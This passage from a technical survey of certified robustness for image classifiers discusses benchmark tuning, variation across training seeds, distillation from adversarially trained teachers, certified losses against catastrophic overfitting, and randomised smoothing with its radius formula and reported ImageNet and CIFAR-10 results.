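CTBench had therefore substantially underestimated some methods, including SABR on Tiny ImageNet, where it had seemed clearly worse than MTL-IBP. With the new settings, SABR generally gives higher clean accuracy at small radii, and MTL-IBP gives slightly higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP each produced some of the best trade-offs, and the differences were small. Part of the improvement for IBP and CROWN-IBP came from restoring the gradual shift from clean loss to certified loss, which more recent work had dropped as unnecessary.

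These figures are probably all somewhat too high, because researchers in this field usually tune on the test images they report results for. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, every resulting trade-off curve was worse than the one tuned on test images, though some of that drop may come from training on fewer images.

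### Differences between training runs

Two networks trained in the same way differ if they start from different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while certified accuracy at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

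Le and Cao then surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, including the one that introduced SABR. The largest improvement they recorded was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. They concluded that such improvements are probably unconvincing.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to certified training, because Le and Cao trained their networks with the ordinary loss, which does nothing to make robustness provable. They also chose radii at which certified accuracy falls steeply, from an average of 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. A network that tolerated a quarter of a grey level more than another could therefore score about 30 points higher.

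Certified training gives much more consistent results. When Mao and colleagues repeated their training with three seeds, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was below 0.7 points for every method and dataset. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found at most about 0.5 points. MTL-IBP's eight-point lead over IBP at 2/255 is far too large to be due to chance. At 8/255, the three-seed averages were 35.23% for MTL-IBP and 34.99% for IBP, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.28, so it is uncertain which method is better. Le and Cao's advice to report the variation is sound for differences this small.

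### Fewer pieces, and the same difficult images

Inside the ball, a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, which meet where an unstable neuron switches on or off. Mao and colleagues call this fragmentation. Certified training leaves fewer unstable neurons than adversarial training, and therefore fewer pieces, which helps both attacks and verifiers. PGD follows the local slope, which better predicts the network's behaviour in the rest of the ball when there are fewer pieces. For MTL-IBP, a single attack step during training was enough in most settings, and more steps lowered certified accuracy. A branch-and-bound verifier also has fewer neurons to split on.

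The MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 still had several thousand unstable neurons per image, between 1.53% and 3.42% of CNN7's roughly 230,000. Reducing the number further does not always improve certified accuracy. The IBP network had fewer unstable neurons, at most 1.26%, but its certified accuracy was eight points lower. Mao and colleagues found that at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest IBP bounds. At large radii, they found no clear relationship.

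The certified methods also tended to fail on the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 5,206 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified for any of the six CTBench networks with certified training, and 2,268 could be certified for all six. If the networks' failures were independent, the expected numbers would be 766 and 18. Some images therefore seem difficult for all of these methods, and Mao and colleagues suggest training on easier images first.

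### Corruptions outside the ball

A certificate covers only the ball it was computed for. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.3, brightening a whole MNIST image by 0.4 takes it outside the ball, even if the digit is still readable. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption that the networks had not seen in training, such as blur, added stripes and changes in brightness. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on the corrupted images by its clean accuracy.

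Certified training beat ordinary training on many corruptions, but its effect varied widely and was sometimes strongly negative. Both certified and adversarial training did badly on changes in brightness. Certified training helped with images reduced to their edges, whereas adversarial training did better on stripes. Results on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 were similar, with gains on local changes such as blur, noise and pixelation, but less resilience than ordinary training to changes in brightness and contrast. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that both kinds of training mainly protect a small ball around each image, and a global change usually falls outside it. Training with a larger ε made little difference for most corruptions, and the networks with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on corrupted images.

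## Using each kind of training to improve the other

The mixed losses in CTBench use an attack from adversarial training, but the certifiable network still learns from scratch. Two methods from 2026 use distillation to train the certifiable network (the student) to reproduce the outputs or internal signals of a finished, adversarially trained network (the teacher). The aim is to pass on some of the teacher's accuracy while keeping the student's robustness provable. Both networks normally have the same CNN7 architecture, although researchers devised distillation to compress large networks into small ones.

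### Matching the teacher's features

CC-DIST, which De Palma (2026) introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares the two networks just before their last linear layer. The values there are the network's *features*. The teacher computes its features on the clean image. For the student, the method computes each feature at a point found by an attack, h, and also the interval from l to u that IBP gives for it over the whole ball. It then shrinks this interval towards the attacked value:

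$$\big[(1-\alpha)h+\alpha l,\;\; (1-\alpha)h+\alpha u\big].$$

The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's feature to the farther end of the shortened interval, added up over all features.

For example, suppose the teacher's feature is 2, the student's attacked feature is 1.5 and the IBP interval runs from 0 to 4.5. With α = 0.5, the value used for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the shortened interval runs from 0.75 to 3 and the penalty is (2 − 0.75)², or about 1.56. With α = 0.01, the value used at 2/255, the penalty is about 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 that the attacked feature alone would give.

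CC-DIST adds this penalty to CC-IBP, a relative of MTL-IBP that averages the logits from the attack and from IBP instead of averaging the two losses. De Palma also ran the same code with the penalty switched off, which isolates the effect of the teacher. These are averages over six runs:

| Dataset and ε | Clean, no teacher | Clean, CC-DIST | Certified, no teacher | Certified, CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
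| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

The improvements are small but clear, except for certified accuracy at 8/255, where the confidence intervals overlap.

The teacher has to be robust, even though the student only copies its features on clean images. In a single run at 2/255 with an ordinarily trained teacher, certified accuracy was 62.52%, about a point lower than with no teacher. A more accurate teacher does not necessarily help. On Tiny ImageNet, De Palma tried a ResNet-18 teacher that was more accurate than the CNN7 teacher on both clean and attacked images, but the student's clean and certified accuracy were both lower. The ResNet-18 teacher had trained for 30 passes through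 the data instead of 100, so longer training might change the result.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, uses the teacher's final output instead. Its loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

- P_t(x) is the list of probabilities that the teacher gives to the classes for the clean image.
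- P_s(x_adv) is the student's list for an attacked version of the same image. PGD makes this version by attacking the student, not the teacher.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's list is from the teacher's. It is zero only if the two are identical.
- L_IBP is the usual IBP loss, computed from the true label and the student's worst-case logits. The teacher plays no part in it.
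- α sets the balance, and was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

AD-CERT differs from MTL-IBP only in that it trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on the attacked image, instead of the correct label. With a label, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit's lead over the others grows, so no finite lead minimises it. With the teacher's probabilities, the best lead is finite. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues think this makes the loss smoother, but they did not test that explanation separately.

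The KL term is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss. As with the other mixed losses, a verifier, here α,β-CROWN, produces the certificates after training.

### What certifiability costs

Since teacher and student share an architecture, comparing them gives an estimate of how much accuracy a CNN7 has to give up before a verifier can prove its robustness:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
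|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

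On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student loses almost 20 points of clean accuracy and 5.3 points of accuracy under attack. It loses 9.5 and 4.0 points at 2/255, and 6.7 and 2.0 points on Tiny ImageNet.

The student has lower clean accuracy than the teacher, but it may not be less robust. At 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the teacher's could be anywhere up to 41.99%. The teacher is therefore at most 6.15 points more robust, and might be less robust.

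"About 0" again means that the verifier failed on all of the first ten images. De Palma checked 500 images for each of his own teachers. He certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet. His Tiny ImageNet teacher was a different network, but ten images are too few to rule out a similar certified share for the teacher in the table.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the choice of teacher. Melis and colleagues picked the 8/255 teacher because it produced a slightly better student, not because it was the best classifier. They also tried the EDAC network from CTBench, which has 78.95% clean accuracy and 42.48% accuracy under attack. With that teacher, the loss would be about 25 points. Across four teachers whose accuracy under attack ranged from 35.93% to 42.55%, the students' certified accuracy stayed between 35.21% and 35.84%.

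Almost all of the drop in accuracy comes from the IBP term. When Melis and colleagues removed this term and distilled from the teacher with 78.95% clean accuracy, the student had 77.08% accuracy on clean images and 41.64% under attack. With the IBP term, a student of the same teacher had 53.49% and 36.46%. CNN7 can therefore copy a robust network quite well, and loses accuracy mainly when it also has to keep its intervals narrow. Copying the teacher's robustness requires training on attacked images. A student that matched the teacher only on clean images had 81.32% clean accuracy but 0.52% under attack.

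### Comparing the two methods

Melis and colleagues also ran AD-CERT and CC-DIST with the same code, teachers and verifier:

| Dataset and ε | AD-CERT: clean | AD-CERT: certified | CC-DIST: clean | CC-DIST: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.20% | 81.04% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% | 35.60% | 54.32% | 34.55% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% | 27.68% | 43.79% | 23.57% |

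On average, CC-DIST had 1.69 points more clean accuracy and 3.52 points less certified accuracy.

Both methods used the settings chosen for AD-CERT, apart from one earlier, untuned value on Tiny ImageNet. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that tuning CC-DIST and its teacher more could narrow the gap, and De Palma's results suggest that it would. In his six runs, CC-DIST's average certified accuracy was 4.6 points higher than in this comparison at 2/255 and 4.0 points higher on Tiny ImageNet. AD-CERT leads those averages by only 0.8 and 0.1 points, and CC-DIST's clean accuracy is still about 2.4 points higher. Neither method is better overall, because AD-CERT probably certifies slightly more images while CC-DIST classifies more clean images correctly.

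The two papers also report different results on what a student should copy, but the results are compatible because the papers distilled logits differently. De Palma got worse results on CIFAR-10 when distilling logits instead of features, whereas Melis and colleagues found logits better. De Palma's logit version mixed IBP bounds into the quantities the student had to match, while AD-CERT keeps them separate.

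Careful tuning can matter more than having a teacher. In the 2026 search by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, MTL-IBP, trained without a teacher, had a certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's best result, with almost the same clean accuracy. None of these papers appears to report a search of that size for a distillation method, so a well-tuned student might do better still.

### Catastrophic overfitting

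Certified training can also help adversarial training. De Palma and colleagues, in the 2024 study that criticised the baselines of De Bartolomeis and colleagues, tuned certified losses for accuracy under attack, whether or not a verifier could prove anything about the resulting networks. They focused mainly on a failure of adversarial training that uses little compute.

Training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) avoids most of the computation of PGD training by using a single attack step, which moves every pixel value by the full ε. Networks trained this way are prone to *catastrophic overfitting*, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high. When De Palma and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM for 30 passes through the data, this happened about halfway through training at ε = 8/255 and by the third pass at ε = 24/255.

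A simple example shows how a network can pass the single-step test and still be vulnerable. Let t be the distance travelled along the FGSM step, from 0 at the original image to 1 at the end, and let the right class lead the others by

$$m(t) = 1 - 3t + 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - \tfrac12).$$

The lead is 1 at both ends but −0.5 in the middle, so the network misclassifies the image halfway along. FGSM tests only the end of the step, so the training loss stays low. PGD with steps a quarter as long would reach the middle and find the error. This is a form of gradient masking that the network learns.

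IBP bounds 1 − 3t below by −2 and the ReLU term below by 0 over the whole line, so its lower bound on the lead is −2. A loss that includes IBP therefore stays high even when the single-step attack finds no error. Training can raise this bound by reducing the slope of 3, and once the slope is below 1, the network classifies every point on the line correctly.

Real networks show a similar pattern. On CNN7 at 24/255, De Palma and colleagues measured an average IBP loss of about 3.3 million after training with N-FGSM, a single-step attack with added noise. The loss was about 210,000 after five-step PGD training and 26,000 after ten-step training. More attack steps thus made the intervals narrower, although the training loss had no term for interval width.

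### Adding a certified loss to a single-step attack

De Palma and colleagues tried three ways to control the intervals directly. One was MTL-IBP, the weighted sum. Another was Exp-IBP, which multiplies the two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

Multiplying the two losses helps with deep networks, where IBP's bounds are enormous before training. At 24/255, the untrained ResNet-18 had an IBP loss of about 2 × 10¹⁶, compared with 870,000 for CNN7. In a weighted sum, a term this large is far larger than the attack loss unless α is tiny, and the α chosen for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 was 10⁻⁸. The logarithm of the Exp-IBP loss is a sum in which 2 × 10¹⁶ becomes about 38, and α could be 0.02.

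The third method, ForwAbs, is a substitute for IBP that needs less compute. It starts with the width of each pixel's interval, 2ε, and multiplies by the absolute values of each layer's weights, ignoring the ReLUs. The resulting output widths are at least as large as IBP's. ForwAbs adds their sum, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the attack loss. This takes one extra pass through the network, compared with about two for IBP.

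All three methods prevented catastrophic overfitting with FGSM on CIFAR-10, at perturbation sizes of both 8/255 and 24/255. IBP could still prove almost nothing about the networks trained with MTL-IBP and ForwAbs, so a modest reduction in the intervals was enough to prevent overfitting without making the network verifiable.

### When this matches multi-step training

Preventing the collapse does not by itself make a single-step method as good as PGD. For a harder test, De Palma and colleagues combined the certified losses with N-FGSM, which avoids catastrophic overfitting at small radii but often not at large ones. These are average accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, after 30 passes:

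| Network | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | Five-step PGD | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13.67% | 12.92% | 12.39% | 15.83% |
| CNN7 | 14.50% | 14.98% | 13.29% | 16.03% |
| Five-layer network | 15.26% | 14.36% | 12.94% | 15.28% |

Exp-IBP and ForwAbs both beat five-step PGD training on average, though on the ResNet-18 the differences are within the variation between runs. Only Exp-IBP matched ten-step PGD, and only on the smallest network. Exp-IBP took slightly less time than five-step PGD, and ForwAbs took much less. Ten-step PGD took almost twice as long as five-step PGD.

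All of these accuracies are low, since guessing alone would score 10%.

Longer training, with 160 passes on CNN7, helped Exp-IBP beat five-step PGD at 8/255, 16/255 and 24/255, but it remained behind ten-step PGD at all three, by 1.7 points at 8/255. With five-step PGD as its attack, Exp-IBP reached 16.45% at 24/255, compared with 15.14% for ten-step PGD alone and 16.73% for pure IBP.

The gains at large radii came with much lower clean accuracy. At 16/255, Exp-IBP had 31.30% clean accuracy and ten-step PGD had 58.44%, although their accuracies under attack were within half a point of each other. At 8/255 their clean accuracies were almost equal, at 76.30% and 77.07%, but N-FGSM, which uses no certified loss, did not collapse there and reached 37.76% accuracy under attack. A certified loss was therefore most useful where single-step training fails. De Palma and colleagues tuned only for accuracy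 under attack, and point out that other settings would give a better balance with clean accuracy.

The results were also worse on harder data. On CIFAR-100, the certified losses stopped the collapse but did not match multi-step training on any of the three networks. With 160 passes at 24/255, ForwAbs reached 4.31% and ten-step PGD reached 6.15%. ELLE, a method that penalises non-linear behaviour between nearby points, also did markedly better than the certified losses on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18, although the certified losses matched or beat ELLE on CIFAR-10 from 20/255 upwards. De Palma and colleagues suspect that the ResNet-18 lacks the capacity to keep its intervals narrow and stay robust on 100 classes. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255, where N-FGSM alone had none. They attribute this to the sensitivity of the weighted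 sum in deep networks.

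## Randomised smoothing: from behaviour under noise to a worst-case guarantee

Most of the certified methods so far compute bounds through a network layer by layer, which restricts them to small networks. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and the vote share alone determines how large a change the new classifier can withstand. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius that the vote share can guarantee. At the time, no other certified defence worked on ImageNet photographs at full resolution.

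The original network f is called the base network. The smoothed classifier g gives the label that f gives most often when random noise η is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise shifts each pixel value independently by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.5, which is half the range from black to white, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of about 0.5 × √3072, or 28. Smoothing certifies predictions against much smaller changes, usually of length 2 or less. Ordinary networks fail on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on images with the same kind of noise.

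### How far an attacker can move the vote

Suppose f assigns class A to a share p of the noisy copies of x. An attacker who changes x by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. Among all regions that contain a share p of the original copies, the one that contains the smallest share of the shifted copies gives the lowest share that A can fall to.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the answer. The worst region consists of the points where the shifted cloud is thinnest relative to the original one. At a point z, the ratio of the two densities is

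$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\delta^{\top}(z-x) - \|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here at right angles to δ.

In that direction the cloud is an ordinary bell curve. Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. For the half-space to contain a share p of the original cloud, its boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, so A still gets at least

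$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the votes. This is more than half as long as

$$\|\delta\| < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. An attack of length 0.5 could reduce A's share from 90% to 61% at worst, and an attack would need a length of at least 0.64 to reduce it to 50%.

If the strongest rival class has a vote share of at most q, the full theorem gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). In practice, researchers usually assume that all the remaining votes go to one rival, which makes the radius simpler to estimate but can make it much smaller. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.38 and the simpler one 0.13.

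The vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer δ, some base network with the same shares has a smoothed version that changes its answer. For a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged and the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. For other networks, the certified radius can be much smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues give an example with one input dimension in which f is wrong in an interval centred on x and right everywhere else. If the interval contains 49% of the noise around x, the vote share there is 51% and, with σ = 1, the certified radius is only 0.025. But the interval contains even less of the noise around any other point, so the smoothed classifier is right everywhere.

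### Why an average gives a worst-case guarantee

A low failure probability normally doesn't rule out a failure at the worst point in a ball, as with the linear score of 3,072 weights. Smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the base network with a classifier that averages the network's answers over a cloud of noisy inputs. Finding one bad point therefore doesn't help an attacker, who has to change the average, and a small shift of the input cannot change that average by much.

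The guarantee therefore covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base network deployed without the vote. In the strip example, the base network misclassifies x, while the smoothed classifier classifies it correctly.

Three probabilities are easy to confuse here:

- **The vote share p** is the chance that the base network gives the winning label to one noisy copy. A share of 90% does not mean that the certificate has a 10% chance of being wrong. It means that the certified radius is 1.28σ.
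- **The error level α** is the largest allowed chance that the sampling procedure certifies a radius in which the smoothed classifier is not actually robust. Researchers usually set it to 0.001.
- **The failure probability of the base network in the certified ball** is a separate quantity, and the certificate puts no useful limit on it.

When the winning label is correct, 1 − p is also the base network's failure probability under Gaussian noise, rather than on points in the ball. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, almost every noisy copy lands at a distance of about 28 from the image. The certified ball in the example has a radius of 0.64, and the chance that a copy lands inside it is below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. The base network could therefore misclassify every point in the ball without measurably changing the vote.

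### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the base network on 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often that label appears.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, put it into the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

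Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The formulas give these radii for smaller samples:

| Noisy copies | Largest radius, if all agree | Radius at σ = 0.5, if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.63 |

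Certified accuracy from smoothing is a slightly weaker claim than certified accuracy from a verifier, since up to one certificate in a thousand may be false. *LipNeXt* (2026), which concerns networks with deterministic ℓ2 certificates, argues that even this error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing the error level α takes many more samples. The second point seems overstated, because with 100,000 samples, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

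Using the smoothed classifier without certifying each answer is faster. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to make an ImageNet prediction from 100 copies, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can use a change slightly shorter than R to bring the vote close to a tie, so that the procedure often abstains even though the winning label has not changed.

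### From errors under noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the same half-space formula to the original network. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and its errors fill a half-space, the nearest error is at a distance of

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

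An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.23. On CIFAR-10, that noise has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. By this account, adversarial examples follow from an ordinary error rate under noise and don't require a strange decision boundary.

The formula is exact only for linear classifiers. Ford and colleagues tested it on neural networks by finding the noise level at which each image had a 1% error rate, then using PGD to search for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images were close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther from the images than predicted.

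Predictions for individual images can be far off. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle", which gave a predicted distance of 0.246 to the nearest image with that wrong label. An attack found one at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every network. If the error rate under noise is μ, at least half of the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a misclassified image. This bounds the distance to an error from a typical noisy image rather than from the clean one, so it cannot replace an attack or a certificate for the clean image.

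The half-space is the extreme case in both papers. It is the worst case for the smoothed classifier, because no other region loses votes faster when the cloud moves, but the best case for the original network, because no other set of errors with the same probability lies farther from typical noisy copies. The same number is therefore a guaranteed safe distance for the vote and an upper limit on the typical distance from a noisy input to the nearest error.

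This link also gives a way to check for gradient masking. Ford and colleagues found that measuring accuracy on corrupted images could distinguish successful defences from those that only made gradients vanish.

### Better base networks

Since the theorem holds for any base network, most later progress has come from base networks whose predictions are more consistent under noise. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used adversarial training to improve this consistency. Their attack averages the network's probabilities over several noisy copies of an image and looks for a perturbation of the image that lowers the average for the right class. They then train the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image.

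An earlier attack had averaged the losses instead, which gives too much weight to copies that the network gets badly wrong. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.01 on another, the loss of the average probability is 0.79, but the average loss is 2.36, almost all of it from the second copy. That copy counts as only one vote, however wrong the network's prediction is. Cohen and colleagues had found attacks of this kind ineffective.

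Ordinary adversarial training does not prepare a network for large amounts of noise. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) reports that a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training had 24.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 when smoothed with σ = 0.5, compared with 40.4% for a network trained on noise and 47.7% for one trained with the method of Salman and colleagues.

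Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, left the classifier unchanged and first removed the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by reconstructing images from noisy versions. The denoiser and classifier together form the base network, so the proof still applies unchanged. The diffusion model works better than a denoiser built for one noise level, apparently because it trains on many. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly classified 72.3% of images denoised by a model trained on the full range of noise levels, and 60.1% of images denoised by a model trained only at σ = 0.5.

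They ran the denoiser once per copy. The usual procedure, which removes the noise over many steps and adds a little fresh noise at each one, produced sharper images but introduced false details that could change the label. A many-step procedure without fresh noise did better than a single step, but took 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

A single denoising step still leaves errors. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier to cope with them. They adjusted the noise on each training image to make the denoised result as hard as possible to classify, then trained on that result. This is adversarial training in which the attacker controls the noise. They certified the finished classifier with the standard sampling procedure, so the guarantee is as sound as that of Cohen and colleagues.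 In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to a many-step denoiser that adapts to the input, and reported gains in clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

These are certified accuracies on ImageNet at three ℓ2 radii. The clean accuracy is for the classifier used at radius 0.5.

| Method | Test images | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
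|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 67% | 49% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 500 | 65% | 56% | 28% | 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 79% | 74% | 40% | 29% |

Each row combines results from classifiers with different noise levels, because more noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. A single classifier would not reach all the figures in a row.

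The 74% was measured on only 100 images, so its margin of error is about nine points either way. Its lead over the 71.1% reported by Carlini and colleagues could easily be chance. A fairer comparison is with Hedayatnia and colleagues' own run of the earlier method, including fine-tuning on denoised images. That run certified 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3.0.

On CIFAR-10 the ranking depends on the radius:

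| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61% | 43% | 22% |
| Salman and colleagues | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| Salman and colleagues, with extra data | 81% | 63% | 37% |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned, CIFAR-10 data only | 76.7% | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned, with extra data | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

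Salman and colleagues also attacked Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, estimating each gradient by averaging over 128 noisy copies of the input. Salman and colleagues' own classifiers had higher certified accuracy than Cohen and colleagues' had under attack, so they must really be more robust, apart from the small chance of false certificates.

The same reasoning allows a comparison with ordinary adversarial training. In the 2023 study by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 61.4% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 72/255, or 0.28. Carlini and colleagues certified 63.8% at the larger radius of 0.5 without outside data, so their smoothed classifier is more robust than that network. However, their system is also much larger, and the adversarial baseline was probably weak. The result may not hold against stronger baselines, since Nandy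 and colleagues state that smoothed models generally do much worse under attack than the best adversarially trained ones.

### The cost of an ℓ∞ guarantee

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 balls. To cover an ℓ∞ ball in d dimensions, an ℓ2 ball must reach its corners, so its radius must be √d times as large. No conversion based on the vote shares alone can do better, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the set of changes to the input that these shares can certify is exactly an ℓ2 ball.

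On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Salman and colleagues reached 68.2% certified accuracy at that radius, with 86.2% clean accuracy. The best CNN7 network trained with an IBP-based loss had a certified accuracy of about 65%, but Salman and colleagues used a larger network and picked the best of all their models, some of which had trained on extra data. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified only 24% to 25% at 1.75, while the IBP-based methods certify about 35% at 8/255.

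Full-size ImageNet images have 150,528 values, so √d is 388 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Other noise distributions may not help much, as Blum, Dick and colleagues suggest in the title of a 2020 paper, *Random smoothing might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images*.

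Higher resolution does not necessarily make the problem worse because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images stay recognisable under more noise. If an image grows from 56 to 224 pixels on each side, averaging each 4×4 block of pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ and the certified ℓ2 radius can both be about four times as large. Since √d also grows by a factor of four, the ℓ∞ radius is unchanged. But even at low resolution, only a small ℓ∞ radius is achievable before the noise hides the object.

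### Inference cost and unsound shortcuts

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image using 100,000 noisy copies, and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image. Adding a denoiser increases this time. Carlini and colleagues could process 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on one A100 graphics processor, so certifying the full test set at one noise level would take about two weeks.

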